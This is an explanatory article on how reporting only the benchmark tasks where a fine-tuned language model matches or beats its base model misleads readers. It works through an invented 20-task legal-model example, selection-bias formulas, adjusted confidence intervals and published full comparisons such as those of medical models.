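# Reporting only the tasks where a fine-tuned model matches or beats its base model

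## What is a table of only the tasks a fine-tuned model did not lose?

Fine-tuning means training an existing language model further on chosen data, usually to make it better at one kind of work. Developers who release a fine-tuned model often publish a table comparing its test scores with the original model's. Some developers test both models on many subjects but report only those where the fine-tuned model scored at least as high as the original. Such a table can mislead readers about what the fine-tuning did, even if every number in it is correct.

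### The two models and the tests

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), developers first pre-train a language model on billions or trillions of examples to produce a "base model", then adapt it to particular uses in post-training. Fine-tuning is part of post-training. The report's example is a general-purpose model that developers train further on a large collection of radiological images.

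People who compare models often use "base model" more loosely, for whatever model the developer modified. *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* (Shibaev, Kudrevskaia et al., 2026) uses the term for models that had already learned to follow instructions before they were fine-tuned for a particular kind of work. The looser sense suits a comparison table better, because the table concerns one change and the base model is the model before that change. The change need not be further training. A developer who compresses a model by storing its numbers less precisely, so that it fits on a smaller machine, also has to check how the scores changed.

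The scores in the table come from benchmarks. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (Stoltz, Taylor and Kumar, 2026) describes a benchmark as a set of inputs with the desired outputs and a method of assessing the answers. Each question or problem in a benchmark is an item. A task is a benchmark, or a part of one that has its own score. GLUE, an older benchmark of language understanding, has nine tasks, including judging whether a film review is positive and rating how similar two sentences are. Its headline score is the average of the nine. The harness is the software that gives the items to a model, extracts the answers and scores them. The suite is all the tasks on which the developer ran both models, including any whose results the developer did not publish.

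Terminology varies in the literature. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide by engineers at the AI company Anthropic, calls a single problem a "task". *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) calls a single problem a "test item" and the set of them an "evaluation". That guidance comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which brings together nine countries and the European Union.

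The difference on a task is the fine-tuned model's score minus the base model's, in percentage points. If the base model gets 122 of 200 items right (61.0%) and the fine-tuned model gets 132 (66.0%), the difference is +5.0 points.

### Twenty tasks, eight rows

Take an invented case. A company fine-tunes a model for legal work and runs both models on a suite of 20 tasks, each with 200 items. The fine-tuned model scores higher on seven tasks, the same on one and lower on twelve. The company prints this table:

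| Task | Base model (%) | Fine-tuned model (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract questions | 61.0 | 66.0 | +5.0 |
| Clause classification | 72.5 | 76.0 | +3.5 |
| Statute lookup | 58.0 | 60.5 | +2.5 |
| Summaries of rulings | 49.0 | 51.0 | +2.0 |
| Reading comprehension | 78.5 | 80.0 | +1.5 |
| Formal logic | 54.0 | 55.0 | +1.0 |
| Instruction following | 77.0 | 77.5 | +0.5 |
| General knowledge | 70.0 | 70.0 | 0.0 |
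| **Average** | **65.0** | **67.0** | **+2.0** |

The company can truthfully announce that its model matches or beats the base model on all eight benchmarks, by 2.0 points on average. The eight rows came from this suite:

| Task | Base model (%) | Fine-tuned model (%) | Difference (points) | Printed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contract questions | 61.0 | 66.0 | +5.0 | yes |
| Clause classification | 72.5 | 76.0 | +3.5 | yes |
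| Statute lookup | 58.0 | 60.5 | +2.5 | yes |
| Summaries of rulings | 49.0 | 51.0 | +2.0 | yes |
| Reading comprehension | 78.5 | 80.0 | +1.5 | yes |
| Formal logic | 54.0 | 55.0 | +1.0 | yes |
| Instruction following | 77.0 | 77.5 | +0.5 | yes |
| General knowledge | 70.0 | 70.0 | 0.0 | yes |
| Translation | 62.0 | 61.5 | −0.5 | no |
| Common sense | 72.0 | 71.0 | −1.0 | no |
| History | 68.5 | 67.0 | −1.5 | no |
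| Biology | 64.5 | 62.5 | −2.0 | no |
| Physics | 57.0 | 55.0 | −2.0 | no |
| Reading of tables | 63.5 | 61.0 | −2.5 | no |
| Search in long documents | 71.0 | 68.0 | −3.0 | no |
| School arithmetic | 82.5 | 79.0 | −3.5 | no |
| Writing short programs | 59.0 | 55.0 | −4.0 | no |
| Repairing programs | 41.5 | 37.0 | −4.5 | no |
| Competition mathematics | 46.0 | 41.0 | −5.0 | no |
| Multi-step use of tools | 52.5 | 46.0 | −6.5 | no |
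| **Average of all 20** | **63.0** | **62.0** | **−1.0** | |

The twelve omitted differences average −3.0 points, so the average over the suite is (8 × 2.0 − 12 × 3.0) / 20 = −1.0, compared with +2.0 for the eight printed rows. A reader who sees only the printed rows would conclude that the model is a legal specialist that lost nothing elsewhere, when it became worse at arithmetic, programming and tool use.

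Losing on twelve of twenty tasks is plausible. Shibaev and colleagues took seven publicly released models that had been fine-tuned to fix reported software bugs, and compared each with its base model on four other coding tasks. They found 18 losses and 10 gains in the 28 comparisons. One of the models, SWE-agent-LM-32B, had gained 33.2 points on SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark its training targeted. It also gained 2.5 points on writing functions from a description, but lost 5.0 on completing half-written functions, 7.2 on repairing broken ones and 2.9 on LiveCodeBench, a collection of self-contained programming problems. A table without those three losses would show only improvements. Shibaev and colleagues included all three, and warned that small differences from single runs deserve little weight, which applies to gains as much as to losses.

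### Choosing tasks before and after the results

The company printed every task whose difference, *d*, was zero or positive and left out the rest. A table is selective in this sense when the developer kept each task because of its result. A reader can check a row by asking whether it would still be there if the difference had been negative.

This rule keeps minus signs out of the table however bad the model is, so a reader learns nothing about the model from their absence. The printed average cannot fall below zero, and how far it exceeds the true average depends on the case. The definition applies whatever the developer's motive. *GardenBench* (2026), a paper on a daily test of language models, describes how providers can publish the benchmarks on which their models perform well and leave weaker results undisclosed. A developer who cuts seemingly uninteresting rows only to save space may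 produce the same table.

Nobody can run every benchmark, so a developer has to choose some tasks, and whether the resulting table is fair depends on when and why it chooses them. Suppose the company had written down, before running anything, that it would report the four legal tasks because lawyers are its customers. Its table would show an average of +3.25 points, which is more flattering than the selective one. But it would still fairly show how the model did on those four tasks, because a loss on statute lookup would have appeared in it.

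A reason for leaving out a task is weaker if it is found only after the results are known. The company may explain that it left out competition mathematics because lawyers don't need it, but the table includes formal-logic puzzles, which lawyers need little more. Dropping a task that turns out to be broken, say because the harness marks correct answers as wrong, is harmless only if the developer would have dropped it whatever the difference between the two models' scores.

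The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to decide what they want to measure before they run anything, choose benchmarks that serve that purpose, and document what they expect each benchmark to measure. It also considers preregistration best practice, meaning that evaluators write down, review and approve the experiments, and even a draft of the report, before they start work with the model under test. The Network wrote this for outside evaluators, and developers will find it harder to follow. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, developers typically alternate between post-training and testing until the model meets their specifications, so they have probably seen many of the results by the time they draw up a table.

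Choosing the tasks in advance does not justify every claim about the results. Shibaev and colleagues observe that people who fine-tune models tend to test them on benchmarks close to the intended contribution. They call this "perfectly rational", but add that such tests cannot distinguish an improvement on one kind of task from a general improvement. Four legal tasks, even if the company chose them in advance, support a claim only about legal tasks.

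### What a selective table is not

Readers easily confuse selective reporting with other ways developers can flatter a model. Training on the test questions, or on text that contains them, inflates the scores, whereas the scores in a selective table may be sound. Publishing the best of many variants selects among models rather than tasks; Stoltz and colleagues mention large providers that tested multiple variants on public chatbot leaderboards in ways that gamed the rankings. Comparing with a weakly prompted base model understates the base model's scores. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu found this problem in seven popular papers on reinforcement learning, which is training by reward. Most of the papers reported scores for the starting model that were well below the official ones, and in quite a few cases the trained model did worse than the starting model did under a proper evaluation. One table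 can have all of these faults, and adding the missing tasks would correct only the selective reporting.

### Who relies on such tables

Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026) argue in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* that press releases and company blog posts now largely define the state of the art for both researchers and the public. Model builders use them to highlight results on benchmarks they choose themselves. Baack and colleagues' dataset has 231 benchmarks from 139 model releases in 2025.

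Chan noted in *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?* (2024) that people use benchmark numbers to decide which model to work with. He added that specific claims about benchmark performance are almost always correct, but the headline claims built on them often mislead. Someone who reads the table's eight rows would conclude that the fine-tuned model can replace the base model on every task without any loss. A law firm that made the switch could expect better answers about contracts, but more mistakes when the model adds up invoices or works through a procedure with several tools.

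Even a real benchmark gain may not carry over to the work. Hua (2026), in *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, followed 297 programmers who lost access to a coding model for 19 days and then got it back. The model scored about 11 points higher on a coding benchmark than the strongest substitute. Access to it raised the share of their code changes that went into a project within a week by 1.4 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. More than nine in ten of their changes went in anyway, so there was little room to improve. Still, before a buyer can ask what results on the full test suite imply for the work, they have to infer those results from the rows in the table, and a selective table makes that first inference unreliable.

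Researchers who build on a method read the table as evidence about the training recipe. From the eight rows, they would conclude that the recipe improves models in general, and they might apply it to a larger model or treat +2.0 points as the result to beat. If a rival method raised the average over all 20 tasks by 0.5 points and its paper reported every task, its gain would look only a quarter as large, even though the first method lowered that average by 1.0 point.

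The omission matters most to people who want to know about losses. Suppose the 20 results came from a model trained to refuse requests for help with weapons. Whoever decides whether to adopt or require this training needs to know how much it weakened other abilities. From the eight rows, they would conclude that it did no harm and may even have helped, when scores fell by a point on average and by 6.5 points on tool use. To catch this kind of damage, Anthropic recommends regression tests, which check whether a system still handles everything it used to. Deleting the losses removes the results that developers run these tests to find.

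## How far can such a table mislead?

The legal company's table showed an average of +2.0 points, while the average across the whole suite was −1.0. This gap could have two causes. In some of the printed rows, the fine-tuned model may be no better at the task and may have just happened to do well on the test items. Some of the deleted rows may be real losses that anyone who repeated the test would find again. These problems need separate checks, because a check that exposes lucky results won't reveal missing losses, and vice versa.

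### Lucky rows

The true difference δ is the number of points by which the fine-tuned model would outscore the base model if a task had unlimited items of the same kind. It is negative if the fine-tuned model would score lower. A real test has a limited number of items, so the measured difference *d* lands somewhat above or below δ by chance. We assume that these chance errors follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a standard deviation of *s* points, called the standard error of the difference. It depends on how many items the task has and how often the two models disagree. For 500 items with disagreement on 12% of them, *s* is about 1.55 points.

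The measured difference can then be written as

*d* = δ + *s*·*Z*

where *Z* is a random number from the standard bell curve, which has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The developer prints the task if *d* is zero or more, which happens when *Z* is at least −δ/*s*. Two standard functions give the rest. Φ(*x*) is the share of the bell curve's area that lies to the left of *x*, and φ(*x*) is the height of the curve at *x*. Because the curve is symmetric, the probability that *Z* is at least −δ/*s* equals Φ(δ/*s*). So Φ(δ/*s*) is the share of such tasks that the developer prints.

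Over all tasks *Z* averages zero, but over the printed ones it doesn't, because the developer has thrown away the low values. The average of *Z* above a cut-off *a* is the integral of *z*·φ(*z*) from *a* upwards, divided by the probability of being above *a*. The slope of φ at *z* is −*z*·φ(*z*), so the integral is simply φ(*a*). With *a* = −δ/*s*, the average of *Z* among printed tasks is φ(δ/*s*)/Φ(δ/*s*), and therefore

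average printed difference = δ + *s*·φ(δ/*s*)/Φ(δ/*s*)

The second term is the overstatement. It is always positive. For *s* = 1.55 points the formula gives:

| True difference δ (points) | Share of tasks printed | Average printed difference (points) | Overstatement (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 3% | +0.59 | 3.59 |
| −2 | 10% | +0.73 | 2.73 |
| −1 | 26% | +0.94 | 1.94 |
| 0 | 50% | +1.24 | 1.24 |
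| +1 | 74% | +1.68 | 0.68 |
| +3 | 97% | +3.10 | 0.10 |

When the fine-tuned model is equal to or worse than its base model, the printed average changes little with the true difference between them. Between δ = −3 and δ = 0, the model improves by 3 points and the printed average rises by about 0.65. The number of rows does change, but the reader can't interpret it without knowing how many tasks the developer ran.

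Such a table can show gains even for a model that is worse than its base on every task. If a model is truly one point worse on each of 20 tasks, it will still match or beat its base by luck on about five of them on average, and the developer will report those with an average gain of 0.94 points. If the errors on different tasks are independent, the developer has an 80% chance of finding at least four tasks to report, and only about one chance in 400 of finding none.

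Retesting the same five tasks with new items would expose the problem. The average would be about −1.0, because the luck that got those tasks into the table would not carry over. Each task would again have a 26% chance of matching or beating the base model, so perhaps one of the five would. *Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity* (2026) describes the same pattern in experiments generally, where candidates picked for their results often do worse in later trials than the first estimates suggested. The items need to be new because rerunning the old ones would change only the randomness in the models' answers and keep any luck in the choice of items.

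The formula treats scores as continuous, but real scores move in steps of one item, so the two models sometimes tie exactly. When δ is zero, this happens on about 5% of 500-item tasks. The developer prints ties too, which lowers the average printed gain from 1.24 to about 1.18 points. Shorter tests have more ties, but they also have more noise, which raises the average by more than the ties lower it. The legal company's tasks had only 200 items each. With the same 12% disagreement, *s* would be 2.4 points, and a fine-tuned model identical in ability to its base would show an average printed gain of about 1.8 points, compared with 2.0 in the company's table.

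Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, checked this kind of arithmetic on language-model systems that rewrite their own instructions. A Qwen model proposes four rewrites, and the system scores each on a small set of items and keeps the best one if it beats the current instruction. For a single candidate, their formula is the one above. If the system keeps a rewrite that is truly worse by one standard error, that rewrite will look 1.53 standard errors better than it is. For the real systems, they allowed for the choice among four rewrites, then compared the predicted overstatement with accuracy on 600 items not used in the choice.

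Across 72 rewrites that the systems accepted in the first round, the predicted overstatement was 9.0 points with 16 selection items, and the observed overstatement was 9.1. With 64 items, the predicted and observed values were 3.8 and 3.2, and with 256 they were 1.3 and 0.1. The differences were much larger in single settings. On one task with 16 items, classifying customers' questions to a bank, the predicted overstatement was 7.0 points and Hu and Tang observed 12.9. The arithmetic is therefore useful for averages over many selected results, but less useful for correcting a particular row. Hu and Tang's systems chose among instructions, while the developer of a selective table chooses among tasks, but both keep a measured difference only when it is favorable.

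Leaderboards have a related problem, because the top model is partly there by luck. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) estimated that the leading scores on 14 benchmarks were 0.09 to 3.86 points too high. On SWE-bench Verified, where two models shared the lead at 79.2%, the estimate was 0.9 points. The leading score on that benchmark rose 13 times during 2025, and seven of those rises were smaller than 0.9 points. The researchers also tried a version of the rerun, ranking the models on half of a benchmark's items and rescoring them on the other half. The leader's score was off by 2.38 points on average, and their correction reduced this to 0.73. Picking the best of many models is a stricter selection than keeping every task where a fine-tuned model matches or beats its base model, so these numbers don't transfer directly to a comparison with one base model.

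### Missing losses

Suppose that fine-tuning truly raises the score by 4 points on ten of the 20 tasks and lowers it by 4 on the other ten. With *s* = 1.55, a true gain of 4 points is measured at zero or above 99.5% of the time, and a true loss of 4 points only 0.5% of the time. The developer will almost always report only the ten gains. The table then has ten rows with an average of +4.0, and chance adds only about 0.02 points to that average.

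Those figures are all correct, and a rerun would confirm them. But a reader who concluded that fine-tuning had improved the model by 4 points across the suite would be wrong, because the average change is zero and half the tasks got worse. Readers can't discover this without the deleted rows, however many times they rerun the printed tasks.

Larger tests don't make a selective table more representative of the suite either, though they do make its rows more accurate. Four times as many items would halve *s*. For the model that is one point worse everywhere, that would cut the share of tasks printed from 26% to 10% and the average printed gain from 0.94 to 0.37 points, and with enough items no tasks would be printed. The table of ten real gains would stay as it was, because larger tests remove only the rows that got there by luck.

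Most real suites probably lie somewhere between these two cases. Suppose the true differences vary from task to task around an average of zero, with a standard deviation of 2 points, and *s* is again 1.55. The developer prints half the tasks, with an average gain of 2.0 points. On a rerun, those tasks would show an average gain of about 1.26 points, so 0.76 points of the printed average was luck. The remaining 1.26 points are a real gain on the chosen tasks, but the suite as a whole gained nothing. The fraction of the printed gain that would remain on a rerun is the variance of the true differences divided by the variance of the measured ones, here 4.0/6.4, or 62%. Hu and Tang use a similar ratio and trace it to the equation animal breeders use to predict how much of the selected parents' advantage will show up in their offspring.

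Restoring the missing rows but printing only the overall average would still mislead readers. With ten gains and ten losses of 4 points each, the average change is 0.0, which suggests that fine-tuning did nothing, when it changed the score on every task. *Position* (2026), a paper on what it takes to support a claim to the state of the art, makes the general point that a model can have the best average and still win on few of the tasks, because it specializes. Someone who uses overall scores to choose a model to tutor chemistry students may get one that is weak at chemistry.

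### Why confidence intervals do not rescue the table

A careful developer might add a 95% confidence interval to each row. For *s* = 1.55, this interval is the measured difference plus or minus 3.04 points. The fine-tuned model is conventionally called "significantly better" on a task if it leads by more than 3.04 points. If there is no true difference, chance produces such a lead on 2.5% of tasks and an equally large deficit on another 2.5%.

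Among printed tasks, the rate of false leads is 0.025/0.5, or 5%, because the developer has deleted the half of the tasks with negative differences, which contained no false leads. With 20 tasks and no true difference anywhere, the chance of at least one false lead is about 40%, whether or not the developer deletes anything. But a reader of the full table would be just as likely to find a false "significantly worse" result, which would be a strong hint that the differences were noise. The selective table omits all such results.

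Statisticians call this problem selective inference, which means drawing conclusions about something that the data singled out. *Optimal Inference After Model Selection* (Fithian, Sun and Taylor, 2014) gives an example close to the selective table. Many research groups each measure one quantity, with a standard error of 1, and apply the usual 5% test only if the result is above 1 or below -1. Among the tested quantities that are truly zero, the test wrongly finds an effect about 16% of the time. The paper argues that a test should be valid given that the question was asked, so the error rate should be 5% among the quantities the groups chose to test. To achieve that, the groups would have to require a result of 2.41 standard errors instead of the usual 1.96.

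The same reasoning applies to a table that lists only the tasks where the fine-tuned model matches or beats its base model. When there is no true difference between the models, the threshold for counting a lead as real must be 2.24 standard errors, or 3.5 points, to keep false leads to 2.5% of the listed rows.

When the fine-tuned model is truly worse, the 95% intervals also contain the true difference less than 95% of the time. Among printed tasks with *s* = 1.55, they contain it 90% of the time if the true difference is −1, 75% if it is −2, and 6% if it is −3. A model that is 3 points worse gets a task into the table only when chance raises the measured difference by at least 3 points, and the interval around that result almost always lies wholly above the true difference. If the true difference is zero, the intervals still contain it 95% of the time, but every interval that misses is too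 high.

The review *Inference conditional on selection* (Neufeld, Perry and Witten, 2026) simulated a researcher picking the highest of several estimates and putting an ordinary 90% interval around it. When there were no true differences among the candidates, the interval contained the true value in under 1% of simulated datasets. That share rose to 78% with moderate differences and 89% with large ones.

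In a further simulation, one candidate was truly best and the researcher widened the intervals with the Bonferroni correction, a standard adjustment for making many comparisons. The widened intervals were right 98% of the time overall, above their 90% target. But when the wrong candidate came out on top by chance, they were right only 81% of the time, and the ordinary intervals were never right. Neufeld and colleagues conclude that a guarantee should hold for the candidate actually chosen, not just on average over all the choices that might have been made. They acknowledge that statisticians disagree about this, and that the stricter guarantee can reduce precision so much that it becomes useless.

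Benjamini (2020), in *Selective Inference*, lists "selection by a table" among the common forms of the problem, in which researchers investigate many things and tabulate a few. One of his examples is a genetic study whose table shows 11 of some 400,000 results. He also argues that, contrary to a popular view, replacing significance tests with confidence intervals does not solve the problem. A study of flu vaccination in pregnancy examined eight associations with autism and mentioned in its abstract the one whose interval excluded "no effect". After correction for the number of comparisons, chance could easily have produced that result.

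Benjamini regards highlighting as unavoidable and even important in science, but he objects to doing it without adjustment. He says the adjustment is easy when the paper reports all the results from which the highlights were chosen. *False discovery rate-adjusted multiple confidence intervals for selected parameters* (Benjamini, Yekutieli and colleagues, 2005) gives one such adjustment. It widens each interval according to how strict the selection was, which limits the expected share of reported intervals that miss the true value. For eight tasks selected out of 20, it uses 98% intervals instead of 95% ones. *Improving the false coverage rate adjusted confidence intervals* (Frostig and Benjamini, 2025) refines the method for results selected because they fall on one side of a threshold, as in a table of tasks where the fine-tuned model matches or beats its base model. The end of the interval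 nearer the threshold moves out about as far as in the 2005 method, the other end stays close to its unadjusted position, and the best estimate shrinks toward the threshold.

The 2005 correction depends on the number of tasks the developer ran, which a selective table usually omits. These methods also wouldn't reveal losses left out of the table. In the example with ten real gains and ten real losses, correctly adjusted intervals around +4 would be narrow enough to confirm every reported gain, but the reader would still know nothing about the other ten tasks.

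### Two demonstrations from time-series research

Researchers who work with time series (sequences of measurements such as a heartbeat or monthly sales) have tried selective reporting on real data. Their datasets correspond to the tasks in a language-model suite.

*The UCR Time Series Archive* (Dau, Bagnall and colleagues, 2018) includes a fictional report of a new method, written with real numbers. The archive then had 85 datasets for testing programs that sort time series into classes. The standard baseline compares a new series with every labeled one, point by point, and gives it the label of the closest. The fictional report compared a method called FQT with this baseline on 20 datasets, and FQT had a lower error rate on all 20. The reductions averaged 2.7 percentage points and ranged from 0.8 to 6.8, with the largest taking the error rate from 14.8% to 8.0%.

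FQT ("first quarter truncation") discards the first quarter of every series and then does exactly what the baseline does. On the full archive, it lowered the error rate by at least one point on 19 datasets and drew or lost on the other 66. The losses were generally bigger than the wins, and on the MedicalImages dataset the error rate rose by 23 points. The fictional table's 20 rows included all 19 wins.

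The comparison has the same structure as one between a fine-tuned model and its base. Many of the test sets are small, and Dau and colleagues did not separate luck from real improvement, so it is hard to say how many of the 20 wins were luck. They mention a researcher whose scores differed from theirs by up to 6 points on some datasets, only because one side had rounded the data to six decimal places and the other to eight. All but two of the 20 wins were smaller than 6 points. But some series may well begin with an uninformative stretch, and deleting it would then really help.

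They concede that a reader would have seen through FQT as soon as the paper explained it, but they reply that plenty of more respectable-looking methods would be "a lot worse on most, a little better on a few". With a new recipe for fine-tuning a language model, readers can't spot the problem from the explanation, because nobody can tell from a description of the training data which abilities will suffer.

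Roque, Soares and colleagues (2024), in *Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting*, asked how many rival methods an author could present as the best by choosing which datasets to report. They compared seven classical statistical models and six neural networks on 13 benchmark datasets (their list has 14 entries). They scored each forecast by its average percentage error, ranked the models on subsets of the datasets, and looked for the subsets on which each model ranked highest.

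By choosing which four datasets to report, reportedly the number most studies use, an author could make six of the 13 models (46%) come first and ten (77%) finish in the top three. With three datasets, the figures were 54% and 92%. With six, 77% could still finish in the top three, but fewer could come first, and the risk of naming the wrong model as best was about 40% lower than with three. One neural network, TCN, ranked anywhere from first to last depending on the dataset, yet an author could present it as the best of the 13 by choosing the right six datasets.

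These percentages describe what a determined author could do. There are hundreds of ways to choose four datasets from 13, and the study counts a model as a possible winner if it wins on at least one of those choices. The study doesn't estimate how often authors choose datasets this way. Its definition of cherry-picking is also broader than the definition of a selective table, because it includes small, unrepresentative selections made at random.

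### What carries over to language models

The selection formula also applies here, because it doesn't depend on the kind of model. It requires a measured difference, roughly normal errors and a developer who reports only ties and wins. Errors are less normal on tasks where both models score close to 0% or 100%. They may also be correlated across tasks, for instance if a fault in the test harness lowers the base model's score on every task. When chance errors are correlated, the average overstatement per reported row stays the same, but the number of rows becomes less predictable, and a lucky developer may be able to report nearly the whole suite.

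The percentages from time-series research don't apply to fine-tuned models, because they depend on how much those methods and datasets differ from one another. The 46% also refers to finishing first among 13 rivals, whereas a fine-tuned model only has to match its base model, which is much easier.

How much of a typical selective table is due to luck depends on how large the true differences are relative to *s*. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (Yang and Chen, 2026) examined 394 pairs of adjacent models on the Open LLM Leaderboard and found that 391 of the score gaps were too small to pass an ordinary significance test. The median gap was 0.17 standard errors. A fine-tuned model with a true deficit of that size would still match or beat its base model on 43% of tasks. But adjacent models have similar scores by construction, and fine-tuning for one kind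 of work can move scores much more. The losses of 5 and 7 points that Shibaev and colleagues found in one bug-fixing model look more like the case of missing losses.

Gains on small tasks are especially suspect. When the true difference is zero, the average printed gain is about 0.8 times *s*, so the noisiest tasks show the largest gains by chance. Language-model suites often mix tasks of very different sizes. In one group of related models, Yang and Chen found that a set of 1,319 school mathematics problems accounted for 91% of the chance variation in a two-task average. The other task, a 14,042-question test of broad knowledge, accounted for 9%.

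Developers of language models also have more to choose from than the forecasters did. *Balance of Benchmarks* (Lin and Lin, 2026) collected developers' published scores for 354 model configurations on 148 benchmarks. Only 10.3% of the possible combinations had a score, or about 15 benchmarks per configuration. Most of the gaps may exist because many benchmarks suit only certain kinds of model. But a reader who sees scores on 15 benchmarks can't tell which of the other 133 the developer also ran.

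## What do full comparisons with the base model show?

Outsiders can find results that a selective table might omit by running the base and fine-tuned models on a broad set of tasks and reporting every score. One research group has done this for medical models and another for many kinds of further training. Both found that training usually raises scores on some tasks and lowers them on others, often in the same model.

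### Twelve medical models

*The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Jeong, Mani and colleagues, 2025) compared ten medical language models and two medical vision-language models, which also accept images, with their base models. Developers had trained the base models, such as Llama 2, on additional medical text, mostly research articles from the PubMed database. The paper reports using 22 text datasets, though it lists only 21, and 8 datasets of questions about images. Of the 21 listed text datasets, thirteen test medical knowledge, for instance with exam questions. The other eight use clinical notes about real patients and ask, for example, whether a patient has diabetes or what an abbreviation stands for.

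Models are sensitive to the layout of a prompt, and the best layout for one model is rarely the best for another. Jeong and colleagues therefore chose the prompt separately for each model. For prompts with three solved examples, they tried 11 layouts with 10 sets of examples and kept whichever of the 110 combinations scored best on a separate set of questions. If a medical model's developer had recommended a layout, they used that one and varied only the examples.

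To allow for luck in which questions the test included, they used the bootstrap. They drew questions at random from the test set, allowing repeats, until they had a new set of the same size, and computed the difference between the two models' scores on it. They did this 10,000 times and took the middle 95% of the differences as a confidence interval. They counted a win for the medical model if the whole interval was above zero, a loss if it was all below zero, and a tie otherwise.

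| Questions | Setting | Comparisons | Won (%) | Tied (%) | Lost (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical notes | no examples | 75 | 28.0 | 36.0 | 36.0 |
| Clinical notes | three examples | 30 | 26.7 | 16.7 | 56.7 |
| Clinical notes | both models trained on the task | 75 | 6.7 | 90.7 | 2.7 |
| Medical knowledge | no examples | 89 | 9.0 | 56.2 | 34.8 |
| Medical knowledge | three examples | 89 | 12.4 | 49.4 | 38.2 |
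| Medical knowledge | both models trained on the task | 26 | 53.8 | 46.2 | 0 |
| Images | no examples | 16 | 6.3 | 75.0 | 18.8 |
| Images | three examples | 16 | 6.3 | 81.3 | 12.5 |
| Images | both models trained on the task | 6 | 16.7 | 66.7 | 16.7 |

The medical models did worst on clinical notes when the prompt included three examples. Of 30 comparisons, they lost 17, won 8 and tied 5, so a table of only wins and ties would have at most 13 rows. The result covers only three datasets, because the notes in the other five were too long to fit in the prompt with the examples.

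With no examples in the prompt, the medical models won 21 of the 75 comparisons on clinical notes, and two models won 13 of those. On some datasets, these two beat their base model, Llama 2 70B, by around 20 points. But Llama 2 70B had not been trained to follow instructions, and it may not have given usable answers without examples. With three examples, one of the two medical models, Clinical-Camel-70B, won none of its three comparisons and lost two.

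On medical knowledge, only BioMistral-7B won more often than it lost both with and without examples in the prompt, and it never lost. BioMedGPT-LM-7B lost 12 of its 13 comparisons with examples. Without examples, the medical models had 8 wins and 31 losses. Jeong and colleagues did not correct for multiple comparisons, so chance would have produced about two wins and two losses in 89 even if no model had truly changed.

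Many of the losses seem to occur because the model doesn't answer in the required form. When the researchers forced every model to pick an answer letter, the loss rate on knowledge questions with three examples in the prompt fell from 38.2% to 14.6%, while the win rate hardly changed. A hospital that feeds the answers into other software would notice such failures, but they don't show that the model has forgotten any medicine.

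The medical models did better when Jeong and colleagues trained both models in each pair on the dataset's training questions before testing them. On medical knowledge, the medical models won 14 of 26 comparisons and lost none, with an average gain of 1.6 points, apparently because their medical training had given them a better starting point for learning these tasks. On clinical notes, 68 of the 75 comparisons were ties. The further training adjusted only a small part of each model, and training the whole model might give different results.

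The ties don't prove that the models were equally good. Five of the image datasets had only 25 test questions each, so even large differences would have counted as ties.

### How the same models could look much better

Jeong and colleagues repeated the comparison on the same models and test questions, but with two common shortcuts. They chose the prompt to suit the medical model and used it for both models, and they counted the higher score as a win without a significance test. On medical knowledge questions with no examples in the prompt, the medical models' win rate rose from 9.0% to 74.2% (from 8 wins to 66). It rose from 28.0% to 60.0% on clinical notes and from 6.3% to 62.5% on images.

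The choice of prompt alone could reverse a conclusion. With three examples and a separate prompt for each model, Clinical-Camel-70B won none of 11 comparisons with its base model on medical knowledge and lost four. When the base model had to use the same prompts as Clinical-Camel, Clinical-Camel won six and lost none. On one task, apart from the choice of examples, the best layouts for the two models differed mainly in the punctuation around the words "Question" and "Answer".

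Skipping the significance test turns nearly every tie into a win or a loss, because two scores are rarely identical. With three examples, the image model LLaVA-Med-7B went from one win in eight comparisons to five. Some other models also had more losses, which made them look worse than the evidence justified.

Jeong and colleagues also checked the nine original reports on these models. Six compared the medical model with its base model, two partly allowed for the effect of the prompt, and none tested whether the improvements were statistically significant. None of the ten text models had previously been tested on questions based on real clinical notes, so the developers had no results on those tasks to omit. Even a report that includes every task the developer ran can miss losses on tasks the developer never tried.

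### Counting the items gained and lost

A difference between two scores also hides changes within a task. *How Large Language Models Balance Internal Knowledge with User and Document Assertions* (2026) compares a fine-tuned Qwen3 model with its base model on MMLU-Pro, a test of broad knowledge. The fine-tuned model got 51 questions right that the base model had got wrong, and 64 wrong that the base model had got right. The score fell by 13 questions, but 115 answers changed between right and wrong.

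Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, made this count for nearly 30 pairs of models before and after training. They used 12 benchmarks (an appendix lists 18), divided into close to 100 subject areas, and ran each dataset at least three times. They call a change from right to wrong "forgetting" and a change from wrong to right "backward transfer". The shares of items that change in each direction add up to the disagreement rate, and backward transfer minus forgetting gives the difference in scores. They argue that one shouldn't offset the other, because remembering one president doesn't help a user who asks about another.

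Most of their items are multiple-choice, so a lucky guess before training and an unlucky one afterwards can look like forgetting. Their correction assumes that a model either knows the answer or guesses evenly among *k* options. For every *k* − 1 wrong guesses, there should then be one lucky one. If the base model gets a share *a* of the items right, its lucky guesses make up (1 − *a*)/(*k* − 1) of all items. The fine-tuned model gets a share *b* right, and multiplying by its share of wrong answers gives the forgetting to expect from guessing:

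(1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)/(*k* − 1)

The formula for gains from guessing is the same. Suppose a model's score falls from 80% to 78% on four-option questions, with 10% of the items going from right to wrong and 8% from wrong to right. The correction is 0.20 × 0.22 / 3, or about 1.5%, and subtracting it from both figures leaves 8.5% forgotten and 6.5% gained. The net change is still −2.0 points.

The correction is probably too small, because the fine-tuned model is likely to have to guess on the same items as the base model. Suppose training changes nothing, and both models know the same 73.3% of the items and guess the rest. Both score 80% on average. The base model guesses right and the fine-tuned model guesses wrong on 26.7% × 1/4 × 3/4 = 5.0% of items, but the formula subtracts only 1.3%. The remaining 3.7% would look like forgetting, and another 3.7% would look like gains.

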